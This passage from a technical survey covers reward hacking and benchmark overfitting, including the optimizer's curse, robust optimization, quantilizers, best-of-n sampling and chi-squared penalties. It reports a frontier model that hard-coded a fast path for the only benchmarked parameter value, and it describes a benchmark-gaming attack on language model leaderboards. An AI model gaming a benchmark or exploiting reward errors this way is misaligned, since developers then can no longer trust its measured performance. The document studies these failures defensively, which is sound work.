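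The evaluator has to require stronger evidence as the run goes on. Suppose there are 10,000 test tasks, eight proposals per round and α = 0.05, and the old and new versions differ on a tenth of the tasks. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest improvement the evaluator can reliably detect is about 1.2 points in the first round and about 3.8 points by round 100, after ten accepted changes.

Reporting several criteria instead of one can undo the Ladder's protection. In a single ranking, only about 11 of 32,768 random submissions would set a record. With many criteria, far more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each new winner reveals something about the test set. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the test size needed for k submissions grows with log k if the number of criteria is fixed. Once the number of criteria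 reaches a constant times log k, the test size must grow with √k, as it does for adaptive questions in general. This holds even if the organizer reveals only which model won.

They also adapted the majority-vote attack to four language model benchmarks, submitting random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models. In one setting, the attacker saw a submission's score on each task only if no earlier submission dominated it. The final rule then ranked first on the reused test but not on held-out data in 95 percent of trials. The rate was 48.5 percent when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. It is still unknown how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

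*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves that k one-bit comparisons on N test cases can inflate a score by order √(k/N), and by no more than that, if the submitted programs can recognize individual cases. Gallego also had three frontier models optimize programs for graphics chips, without asking them to game the benchmark. Of 53 programs that ran faster on the measured settings, 16 did not keep the gain on a held-out setting, two of them because they had reached the limits of the hardware. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 added a special code path for the only value of a parameter that the benchmark measured. The program became 8 times as fast at that value but 10 percent slower than the original at the held-out one.

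Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks gives far more feedback than any of these selection schemes. With k = 1,000,000 one-bit answers on N = 10,000 tasks, √(k/N) is 10, so the bound rules out nothing. To measure how well the trained policy does on average, the developer needs tasks whose results have never influenced training.

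## Guarantees from robust optimization against a chosen set of errors

Robust optimization accounts for errors before an option is chosen, whereas fresh data can reveal an inflated score afterward. The designer specifies a set of possible errors and picks the option with the best worst-case score over that set. If the actual error is in the set, the chosen option performs at least as well as its worst-case score, however hard the optimizer searches.

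### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even though each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, the highest one is too high on average because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. In the paper's simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, every option is worth exactly 0 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with ten and about 3.2 with 1,000.

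Ben-Haim's proof takes one line. As in the proof of the 2ε bound, V is the true value, P is the estimate, b is the best option and c is the one with the highest estimate. Then

P(c) − V(c) ≥ P(c) − V(b) ≥ P(b) − V(b).

Because V(b) is at least V(c) and P(c) is at least P(b), P(c) − V(c) is at least P(b) − V(b). The estimate for b is unbiased, so P(b) − V(b) averages zero, and the expected disappointment P(c) − V(c) cannot be negative.

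Disappointment differs from regret because, when all the options are equally good, the decision maker is disappointed but loses nothing by the choice. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the best one has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time. The average disappointment is 0.54, and the average regret is about 0.32. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave the average disappointment as 0.22, which they corrected in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation.

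Averaging over many decisions reduces a forecast's random error but does not remove the bias. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes making a separate choice between two options in each of many groups. If a hospital picks the better-looking of two equally good treatments for each of 100 patient groups, its forecast of the average benefit will be about 0.56 standard deviations too high.

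Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The decision maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the options' values before seeing any estimates, and ranks the options by their expected values given the estimates. If values and errors both follow bell curves, with prior mean m, prior variance τ² and error variance σ², the corrected estimate is

m + (P(x) − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With ten options, m = 0 and both variances equal to 1, the highest raw estimate averages 2.18, and the option with that estimate is worth 1.09 on average. The formula halves each estimate, which removes the bias. The ranking changes only if some estimates are noisier than others. For example, an estimate of 3 with error variance 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with error variance 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6 and so ranks higher.

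The correction depends on the prior. If all ten options are actually worth 0, halving the highest estimate still leaves it 0.77 too high. Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get the necessary distributions, whereas robust optimization needs only a range for each error.

### Tiny errors in linear programs

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard library. They solved each one as given, then made random changes of up to 0.01 percent to the coefficients that looked like measurements. They left simple fractions and whole numbers alone, since these probably describe a problem's structure.

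*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) reports that in 13 of the 90 programs, the solution then violated some limit by more than 50 percent of the limit's value. The violation exceeded 100 percent in six of those 13 programs and reached 210,000 percent in a program called PILOT4.

One constraint in PILOT4 shows how small errors can do this. It requires one quantity to exceed a sum of others by at least 23.4. At the computed solution the quantity is about 104,958 and the sum is about 104,935, so the constraint holds with nothing to spare. If the coefficients in the sum are off by 0.1 percent, the sum can rise by 105, which is about 450 percent of the required margin. With independent random errors of up to 0.1 percent, the solution violates this constraint half the time. (A survey by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), *Robust optimization*, gives the 450 percent figure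 for errors of 0.01 percent, but the coefficients and solution imply 0.1 percent, as the 2009 book has it.)

The solver left no margin for these errors because a margin would have worsened the objective, not because anyone set out to exploit them. Protecting the solutions against errors of 0.1 percent worsens the objective by less than 1 percent in all 90 programs.

### Optimizing against the worst case

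Let f(x, u) be the value of decision x when the unknown data are u. The uncertainty set U contains all the data values that the designer wants to guard against. The robust problem is

max over x of min over u in U of f(x, u).

If the true data are in U, the chosen decision is worth at least this max-min value. The decision must also satisfy any constraints for every u in U. Ben-Tal and colleagues state that this definition assumes the designer must decide before learning the data, cannot accept any constraint violation while the data are in U, and takes no responsibility if the data fall outside U.

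When every score may be off by the same ε, each option's worst-case value is P(x) − ε, so the robust choice is the option with the highest score and the 2ε bound applies. Robust optimization can change the choice when some scores are less certain than others. For example, it prefers a score of 0.8 that may be off by 0.1 to a score of 0.9 that may be off by 0.3, because their worst-case values are 0.7 and 0.6.

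A set usually contains infinitely many possible data values, but linear programs can be solved without checking them one by one. If each coefficient has its own range, the solver can use the worst end of each range, and the result is another linear program. Other problems, such as those with quadratic constraints, can become NP-hard. For quadratic constraints whose uncertain parameters each have their own range, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's survey gives an efficient approximation. Every decision it accepts is safe for all of U, and every decision it rejects would fail if the errors were π/2, or about 1.57, times as large. An optimizer using this approximation therefore can't exploit any error in U, though it may miss a better decision that is also safe.

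Robustness can worsen a design's nominal performance by more than 1 percent. The same survey designs an antenna from 40 concentric rings, each with an adjustable weight. The signal should be about 1 in the wanted directions and as weak as possible elsewhere. With exact weights, the best design keeps the unwanted signal below 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1 percent in the weights, the unwanted signal reached between 97 and 536 in 100 trials, because the design relied on very large terms canceling out. One robust design has an unwanted signal of 0.065 with exact weights, 3.6 times the nominal design's figure, but it stayed below 0.072 even with errors of 2 percent, 20 times the size it was built to withstand.

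### A budget of uncertainty

Guarding against the worst end of every range can be wasteful, since independent errors rarely all point the same way. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a budget Γ, the number of coefficients that may take their worst values at the same time. Take the limit Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b, where each coefficient may differ from its listed value āⱼ by up to dⱼ. The robust version is

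Σ āⱼxⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b.

More than Γ coefficients will usually be wrong, but many of their errors cancel. If the n errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of exceeding the limit is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)).

For example, a truck can carry 10,000 kg, and each crate has a listed weight of 20 kg that may be off by up to 2 kg:

| Protection | Crates loaded | Chance of overloading | Price of robustness |
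|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | About 50% | 0 |
| Γ = 68 | 493 | At most 1% | 1.4% |
| Γ = 117 | 488 | At most one in a million | 2.4% |
| Every crate at 22 kg | 454 | 0 | 9.2% |

Giving up seven crates cuts the risk from 50% to 1%. Ben-Tal and colleagues question how much such a probability means to someone who faces a risk only once, such as a pension saver.

The savings depend on the errors being independent. If the supplier puts an extra kilogram in every crate, each crate is still within its range, but 493 of them weigh 10,353 kg. The plan with 454 crates remains safe.

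The program's own choices can also break the probability bound. Suppose 5,000 crates each weigh exactly 20 kg, and a faulty scale gives readings spread evenly between 18 and 22 kg. A program that loads the crates with the lowest readings first, with the budget set for a 1 percent risk, will load about 540 crates. Their readings average 18.2 kg, but the crates weigh 10,800 kg in total. This is the optimizer's curse. The errors were symmetric across all the crates, but the program selected crates whose readings were too low. If the program instead adds 2 kg to every reading, it loads about 495 crates, which weigh 9,900 kg.

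Ben-Tal and colleagues also point out that a statistical model of measurement error may describe how readings vary around the true value, whereas the planner needs to know how the true value varies around a reading. They argue that often we can say only that the true value lies within some interval of the reading. A guarantee based on that interval alone still holds for whichever option the optimizer selects.

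### Uncertain probabilities

Distributionally robust optimization applies the max-min idea to a probability distribution. The designer has an estimated distribution Q₀ for the data, surrounds it with a set 𝒬 of similar ones, and solves

max over x of min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[f(x, u)],

where E_Q is the expected value under Q. If 𝒬 contains every distribution on U, the problem is the ordinary robust one.

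A common choice of 𝒬 limits the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the average under Q₀ of (Q/Q₀ − 1)². Doubling the frequency of cases that make up a fifth of the total, at the expense of all the others equally, gives a divergence of 0.25. For every distribution with a divergence of at most ρ,

E_Q[f] ≥ E₀[f] − √ρ · SD₀(f),

where E₀ and SD₀ are the mean and standard deviation under Q₀. A decision with a mean value of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 is therefore worth at least 0.7 on average whenever ρ is 0.25.

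Rare cases can still become much more common within such a set. At a divergence of 0.25, a case with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can become about 17 times as likely. But every distribution in the set gives zero probability to cases that Q₀ rules out. To guard against such cases, a designer can instead use Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If a decision's value changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving the distribution by at most d lowers the decision's expected value by at most L·d.

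### Uncertain consequences over many steps

A Markov decision process is a model of decisions made in sequence. The current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a robust version, the planner knows only a set U(s, a) of possible probabilities for each state s and action a. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed that the planner can still solve the problem recursively:

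W(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·W(s′) }.

W(s) is the guaranteed value of state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and γ is the weight on future rewards. The sum runs over the possible next states s′.

The equation requires an independence assumption called rectangularity, under which choosing the worst probabilities for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other. The planner can then find each minimum separately. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that without some such structure, the problem is NP-hard in general.

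A planner can always make a set rectangular by enlarging it. The guarantee stays valid but may become very weak. For example, a robot might have to cross ten corridors, each with a breakdown risk between 0 and 10 percent, where tests have shown that the ten risks average 5 percent. In the worst case, five corridors have a 10 percent risk and the others have none, so the robot gets through 59 percent of the time. Making the set rectangular drops the known average and allows a 10 percent risk in every corridor, which lowers the guarantee to 35 percent. If another route works half the time, the planner will choose it and give up at least 9 percentage points in success rate.

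### When the truth can leave the set

Engineers can determine how large the set should be for the antenna by measuring manufacturing errors. These errors don't grow when an engineer searches through more designs, and nobody gains by making them larger.

A supplier who is paid by weight does gain from heavier crates. If the supplier learns that the trucking firm allows for 22 kg per crate, it can pack 23 kg, and even the fully protected load of 454 crates then weighs 10,442 kg. If the firm allows for 23 kg instead, the supplier may just pack 24. The max-min theorem is still true, but its condition no longer holds, because the supplier chose the weight after seeing the set.

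Reward models raise a similar problem, since training moves the policy away from the outputs on which developers measured the error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses an uncertainty set that contains every reward function with a given correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. Training cannot push the true reward out of this set, because membership depends only on the base policy's behavior, which stays fixed. But the set provides weaker guarantees as training proceeds.

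To see why, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The true reward then equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The remainder could be anything, so in the worst case it is lowest where training has raised the policy's probabilities most. Let G be the trained policy's average proxy score and χ² its divergence from the base policy. Liu and colleagues prove that

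true improvement ≥ r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

For a numerical example, let the proxy scores follow a bell curve under the base policy, and let training reweight outputs by exp(β × score), as before. Then G = β and χ² = exp(β²) − 1. With a correlation of 0.8 the bound gives:

| Optimization pressure β | Gain in proxy score | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
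| 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 2 | −2.6 |

The actual gain may be much larger. If the remainder is noise unrelated to what training favors, the true gain at β = 2 is 1.6. But a developer who knows only the correlation cannot tell this case from the worst one, and so has to stop early when relying on the guarantee.

Liu and colleagues train the policy to maximize this bound. The method in *Correlated Proxies* also penalizes divergence from the base policy, but much less when the correlation is low. At r = 0.3, its penalty has a weight of 0.95 relative to the proxy score, compared with 3.2 for the max-min method. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards, as expected, since the method optimizes them. More tellingly, their policies also had higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations between proxy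 and true reward.

The theorem excludes policies that produce any output the base policy never produces, because a correlation measured on the base policy doesn't constrain the rewards for such outputs. Outputs that the base policy produces very rarely are nearly as much of a problem. If a policy always produces an output that the base policy produces once in 1,000 times, χ² is 999. Even with a proxy score of 3, the guaranteed gain at r = 0.8 is then about −16.5. The developer also needs to know r. If the developer believes the correlation is 0.8 but it is actually 0.6, the guarantee at β = 0.75 is 0.10, not the 0.34 the developer would calculate.

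A designer can get a stronger guarantee by assuming more about the true reward. In a variant of their method, Liu and colleagues assume that it is a weighted sum of known features. This assumption rules out many of the worst remainders and lets the designer see which features the worst-case reward penalizes. But the true reward may depend on something missing from the list of features, which would put it outside the set the guarantee covers.

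*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead reduces each reward in proportion to its estimated uncertainty, which combines uncertainty in the learned model with uncertainty about what people prefer. The discount can help only where the estimated uncertainty is high. A badly wrong reward with low estimated uncertainty remains almost unchanged, and a strong optimizer will favor outputs with such rewards.

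Developers can update the set of errors during training. They can train a policy a little, collect true rewards for its new outputs, estimate the correlation again and use the new policy as the next base policy. Each round then has its own guarantee, and the policy doesn't have to move far from its base in any round. In the example above, stopping at β = 0.75 guarantees a gain of about a third of a standard deviation per round.

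Each update requires a new batch of true rewards, and the gain from updating can shrink if the correlation falls among high-scoring options, as it does in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example. At a correlation of 0.3, the largest gain the bound can guarantee in one round is 0.03.

Updating also works less well when the other side can change the true values between measurements. The trucking firm could weigh a sample of crates every week, but if the supplier can repack them at will, last week's weights are a poor guide to this week's. If a crate's weight can change by at most 0.5 kg per week, the firm can assume that every crate weighs 0.5 kg more than last week's maximum and never overload a truck, provided that its sample included the heaviest crate.

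## Proofs about reward models that are accurate on average

A reward model's low average error on the base policy's outputs gives protection against an optimizer that has to stay close to the base policy, but not against one that can choose any output.

### How far an average error can grow

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base policy produces output y, and π(y) the probability that the trained policy does. Suppose that no output is more than M times as probable under π as under π₀. With P for the score and V for the true value, as before,

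E_π|P − V| = Σ π₀(y) · [π(y)/π₀(y)] · |P(y) − V(y)| ≤ M · E₀|P − V|.

E_π is the average over the trained policy's outputs, and E₀ is the average over the base policy's. In the earlier example, one of 1,000 options is worthless but has a score of 1. If the base policy picks every option equally often, its average error is 0.001. A policy with M = 10 has an average error of at most 0.01. A policy that always picks the same option has M = 1,000, so the bound rises to 1, and the policy's error equals that bound if it picks the worthless option.

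The proof of the 2ε bound also works here. Let a be the average error under the base policy, and let the optimizer pick the policy with the highest average score among those within the limit M. The true value of that policy is at most 2Ma below that of the best policy within the limit. This benchmark is weaker than the earlier one because a much better policy may lie outside the limit.

### Quantilizers

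The policy with the highest average score within the limit gives the top-scoring outputs M times their base probability, working down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as sampling from the top fraction q = 1/M of the base policy's outputs. Jessica Taylor named an agent that does this a quantilizer, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

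In the example, let the other 999 options have true values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The quantilizer then does as follows:

| Fraction q | Options it draws from | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 0.045 | 45 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 |

Taylor's main theorem bounds the expected costs that the score leaves out. A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. Suppose the base policy imitates human traders, and one in a million of their actions sets off a market crash that costs $1 billion. The expected cost per action is then $1,000 for the base policy, at most $10,000 for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most $100,000 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

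The theorem holds for every non-negative cost, including costs that nobody thought of. No other policy with this guarantee has a higher average score. If a cost falls on a single action, keeping it within 1/q times the base cost means keeping the action's probability within 1/q times its base probability. The guarantee therefore limits the probability of every action. A policy gets the highest average score within these limits by giving each action as much probability as allowed, starting with the highest-scoring, until the total reaches 1.

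Quantilizers also solve a robust optimization problem. Suppose a developer knows only that the proxy overrates the base policy's outputs by at most k on average. In the worst case, all of this error falls on the outputs whose probability the optimizer has raised the most. A quantilizer raises probabilities by a factor of at most 1/q, so its true value is then k/q below its proxy score. The policy with the highest worst-case true value is therefore a quantilizer, with q chosen to maximize the top fraction's average proxy score minus k/q. In the example, k is 0.001, the actual error is the worst possible one, and the best q is 0.045.

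The guarantee weakens when an agent acts repeatedly. If a language model chose each word of a 20-word sentence with a separate 0.5-quantilizer, it could make a particular sentence about a million times as probable as it was without quantilization. A single 0.5-quantilizer over whole sentences could at most double the probability, but it would have to rank sentences instead of individual words.

MIRI lists another weakness of quantilizers when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose the side effects of ordinary trades cost bystanders $1,000 on average and also bring them $1,000 in benefits. A 0.01-quantilizer may raise the average cost to $100,000, and nothing ensures that the benefits also rise.

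### Squared error and coverage

A limit on the largest probability ratio is strict, because a single rare output can break it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use averages instead. They measure the reward model's error by its mean square under the base policy,

ε² = E₀[(P − V)²],

and compare an algorithm's output with that of some better policy π\*. Coverage enters through the coefficient

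C = Σ π\*(y)² / π₀(y),

which is the average of π\*(y)/π₀(y) over the better policy's outputs. It equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence χ² between the two policies. A larger C means worse coverage. If one base output in 50 is correct, and the better policy produces only correct outputs, in the same proportions as the base policy does, C is 50.

C and ε² belong together because of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For any policy π with coverage coefficient C(π),

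E_π|P − V| ≤ √(C(π) · ε²).

A reward model with ε = 0.01 has an average error of at most 0.1 on the outputs of a policy whose coefficient is 100.

Even an ideal algorithm can't avoid some loss. Suppose the base policy produces 100 kinds of answer equally often and the reward model gives them all a score of 0. One kind is actually worth 0.5 and the others are worth 0. The mean squared error is 0.5²/100, so ε is 0.05. A policy that always gives the valuable kind has C = 100. But the scores don't show which kind that is, so an algorithm can only guess, and in the worst case its average reward is at least 0.495 lower than that policy's.

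Huang and colleagues prove a general version. For any algorithm and any C of at least 16 that is possible under the base policy, there is a reward model, a true reward and a better policy for which the algorithm loses at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the unavoidable loss is 0.125. If C rises to 400, the loss doubles to 0.25, and the developer would have to halve ε to bring it back to 0.125. More computing power doesn't help, because the missing information is in neither the scores nor the base policy. In the example with 100 kinds of answer, the loss is a missed improvement, and the algorithm does no worse than the base policy if it picks a kind at random.

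### Why best-of-n first improves and then fails

Best-of-n sampling returns one of n draws from the base policy, so it makes no answer more than n times as probable as the base policy does. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most n, and its average error is at most √(n·ε²).

More draws make it likelier that a good answer is among the candidates, but they also admit rarer answers with larger errors. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that once n exceeds a constant times C·log(1/ε), the loss is at most a constant times

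C · log(1/ε) / n + √(n · ε²).

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and with every constant set to 1, the two terms are:

| Draws n | Too few good candidates | Overrated candidates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 10,000 draws the bound no longer rules out anything.

The decline can actually happen and is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose one answer in 400 is worthless but scores slightly more than 0.2, while all the others are worth 0.2 and are scored correctly. Then ε is about 0.01. A single draw is worth 0.1995 on average. With 400 draws, at least one worthless answer appears 63 percent of the time and is selected because it has the highest score, so the average value falls to 0.07. With 4,000 draws, the average is almost zero.

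Even with the best choice of n, the loss may be larger than necessary. Huang and colleagues prove that for every n there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-n loses about ε^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms, while the unavoidable loss is only about ε. If ε is 0.001, that is a loss of about 0.01 instead of 0.001.

Best-of-n does much better if every ratio π\*(y)/π₀(y) is small, not just the average. This holds when answers are either right or wrong and the better policy is the base policy restricted to right answers, because every right answer then has the same ratio, C. About C·log(1/ε) draws then reduce the loss to about √(C·ε²·log(1/ε)). For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 46 draws and a loss of about 0.07, again with constants set to 1.

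With finer grades of quality, the largest ratio can be much larger than C. For example, if the better policy gives an answer probability 10⁻⁶ and the base policy gives it probability 10⁻¹², the ratio for that answer is a million, but the answer adds only 1 to C.

### A penalty that stops the decline

In best-of-n, the number of draws determines both how well the algorithm searches and how far it moves from the base policy. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their target is the policy that maximizes

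average score − (τ/2) · χ²,

where χ² is the policy's divergence from the base policy and τ is the weight of the penalty. A smaller τ means stronger optimization. The solution has a simple form:

π(y) = π₀(y) · max{0, (P(y) − λ)/τ}.

The cutoff λ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below λ get probability zero. Above λ, the ratio of an answer's probability to its probability under the base policy increases linearly with its score.

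A simplified version of the proof takes three lines and resembles the proof of the 2ε bound. P(π) is a policy's average score, and V(π) is its average true value.

1. V(π) ≥ P(π) − √(C(π)·ε²) ≥ P(π) − (τ/2)·C(π) − ε²/(2τ), because a geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean.
2. P(π) − (τ/2)·C(π) ≥ P(π\*) − (τ/2)·C, because π maximizes the penalized score.
3. P(π\*) ≥ V(π\*) − √(C·ε²), by Cauchy-Schwarz.

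Together the lines give

V(π\*) − V(π) ≤ √(C·ε²) + (τ/2)·C + ε²/(2τ).

Setting τ = √(ε²/C) makes the right side 2√(C·ε²), which is eight times the lower bound. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.063. The first line is important because the error that π can exploit depends on how far π has moved, and the penalty is based on exactly that distance. The remaining term, ε²/(2τ), is the same for every policy.

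Huang and colleagues sample from this policy without training a new model:

1. Draw n answers from the base policy, score them, and find the cutoff λ at which the average of max{0, (P − λ)/τ} is 1.
2. Go through the answers one by one, and accept each with probability max{0, P − λ}/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible score.
3. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return a fresh draw from the base policy.

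The method needs about R/τ draws times a logarithmic factor, and R/τ is about 320 in the example. Further draws bring the sampling closer to the same target policy, so they can't push performance below the bound, though performance that starts out better than the bound may still decline. No algorithm of this kind can reach the optimal loss in every problem with fewer than about 1/ε draws, which is 100 here.

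The best τ depends on C and ε, and a developer may know neither. A developer who knows only ε can set τ = ε, which makes the bound above ε·(√C + C/2 + ½), or 0.087 in the example. The gap between this bound and the one for the best τ is larger for poorly covered policies. At C = 400, setting τ = ε gives a bound of about 2.2, which is too large to rule anything out, while the best τ gives 0.4.

### Why the usual penalty is too weak

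Language model developers usually penalize a different distance, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained policy's outputs. With a KL penalty of weight τ, the best policy is the base policy with each probability multiplied by exp(P(y)/τ) and then rescaled so that they sum to 1. This is the exponential reweighting from Dandapanthula and colleagues' example, with optimization pressure 1/τ.

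The logarithm in the KL penalty grows slowly, so very large ratios add little to the penalty. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and τ is 0.05, a KL penalty allows a ratio of up to about e²⁰, or 485 million, while the chi-squared penalty never allows more than 21. Simulating the KL policy by rejection sampling can also require hundreds of millions of draws.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give an example with four answers. With their parameter set to 1,000, it looks like this:

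| Answer | Base probability | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Overrated | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

The reward model learned from 1,000 labeled pairs of answers. About 14 percent of the time, neither of the rare answers appears in such a sample, so the data cannot show which one is excellent. No algorithm can reliably find the excellent answer in that case, but a good one should at least settle on the decent answer. The two penalties lead to the overrated answer this often:

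| Penalty weight τ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | 2.6% |

A KL penalty with a weight of τ = 0.15 works fairly well in this example, with an average true value of 0.47, but such a heavy penalty also limits how much the policy can favor answers that the reward model correctly rates higher. If two equally common answers are worth 0.5 and 0.3, this policy still gives the worse one 21 percent of the time, while a policy with a chi-squared penalty and τ = 0.05 never gives it.

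The gap widens as the reward model improves. If the two misjudged answers were a thousand times rarer, a KL penalty would still need a weight of about 0.054 to keep the overrated answer below 1 percent. A chi-squared penalty with a weight of 0.001 would keep it below 0.03 percent. In a more elaborate example, Huang and colleagues prove that no weight gives the KL penalty a guarantee like the chi-squared penalty's.

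The chi-squared penalty can also be turned into a training method by changing one line of a standard algorithm, direct preference optimization. The method keeps a KL term for technical reasons. It assumes that people prefer one answer to another with odds of e^d to 1 when its true reward is higher by d. The bound it guarantees contains a large factor, e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. If people prefer the best answer to the worst 99.3 percent of the time, R is 5 and the factor is about 22,000.

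### Measuring error and success by comparisons

People who label data for reward models usually pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that theorems should therefore measure both error and success by comparisons. Pairwise error, written e here, is the probability that the reward model and the true reward rank two outputs from the base policy differently. A policy's win rate is the probability that its output beats one from the base policy. A tie counts as half in both definitions.

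By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The proof shows that for any M, its win rate falls short of a better policy's by at most

(M + n) · e + E_M + ½ · exp(−n/M).

E_M is the sum of max{0, π\*(y) − M·π₀(y)} over all outputs y, the total amount by which the better policy's probabilities exceed M times the base policy's. Sriraman and Block prove a matching lower bound. For every algorithm, there is a problem on which it does worse than some better policy by at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M·e + E_M.

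The guarantee for best-of-n still weakens as the number of draws grows. Suppose the reward model misjudges one pair in 1,000, and the better policy never makes an output more than 20 times as probable as the base policy does. With 64 draws, best-of-n loses at most about 10 percentage points of win rate. With 1,000 draws, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer limits the loss.

Sriraman and Block again remove the decline with a penalty, this time on the policy's own E_M. The resulting policy samples from the top 1/M of the base policy's outputs by score, so it is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The algorithm draws n answers and returns a random one from the top n/M. With M = 20 and 1,000 draws, it picks randomly from the top 50. The loss is provably at most 2M·e + E_M + 1/n, which is 4.1 percentage points in the example. More draws only lower this bound, but the developer still has to choose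 M.

Huang and colleagues proved that even well-tuned best-of-n can be far from optimal, while Sriraman and Block proved that it is nearly optimal. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the reward model and give different guarantees about the policy.

Squared error and pairwise error do not bound each other. If the pairwise error is zero, multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at zero but changes the squared error enormously. Conversely, suppose half the answers are worth 1, the rest are worth between 0 and 0.01, and each score is off by 0.02 in a random direction. The squared error is only 0.0004, but the reward model ranks the equivalent of at least one pair in 16 wrongly, though most of those mistakes hardly affect average reward.

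Unlike average reward, win rate depends only on which answer is better, not on how much better it is. To show that best-of-n can lose too much average reward, Huang and colleagues rely on rare answers whose true values are far from their scores. These answers barely affect win rate. The chi-squared policy chooses answers by how far their scores exceed a cutoff, so it uses distances that don't affect win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that this policy's loss in win rate can be any number of times larger than the quantilizer's, even with the best τ.

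When every answer is either right or wrong, the two analyses agree. A policy's win rate is then ½ plus half the gain in accuracy, so raising accuracy from 60 to 80 percent gives a win rate of 60 percent. In both papers, well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in this case.

Win rate is a reasonable target for a chatbot's style, but it doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are. A coding agent could beat the base policy 95 percent of the time and delete the user's files the other 5 percent. Sriraman and Block also prove that if rewards have no upper limit, the pairwise error can shrink toward zero while the loss in average reward grows arbitrarily large, whatever the algorithm.

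Their bounds also weaken when the comparison is against another model. If that model makes some outputs L times as probable as the base policy does, the error term grows by a factor of L. With L = 50, M = 20 and e = 0.001, that term alone reaches 1.

### Outputs that the base policy almost never produces

All these guarantees start from an error measured on the base policy's outputs, and none of the theorems shows developers how to measure error on outputs that the base policy almost never produces. Suppose physicians review 10,000 notes drafted by the base policy and find no case of a dangerous mistake that the reward model overlooks. They can be 95 percent confident that the base policy makes that mistake in fewer than 3 notes in 10,000. A trained policy with M = 33 could still make it in 1 percent of its notes, and one with M above about 3,300 could make it in all of them. The safe value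 of M grows only in proportion to the number of notes reviewed.

Long outputs use up this allowance quickly. If training makes each token in a 1,000-token answer 1 percent more probable, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as probable. The relevant ratio may be much smaller if the reward model's errors depend only on an answer's content, since many wordings share the same content. But a developer can use that smaller ratio only if they know which features of an answer the errors depend on.

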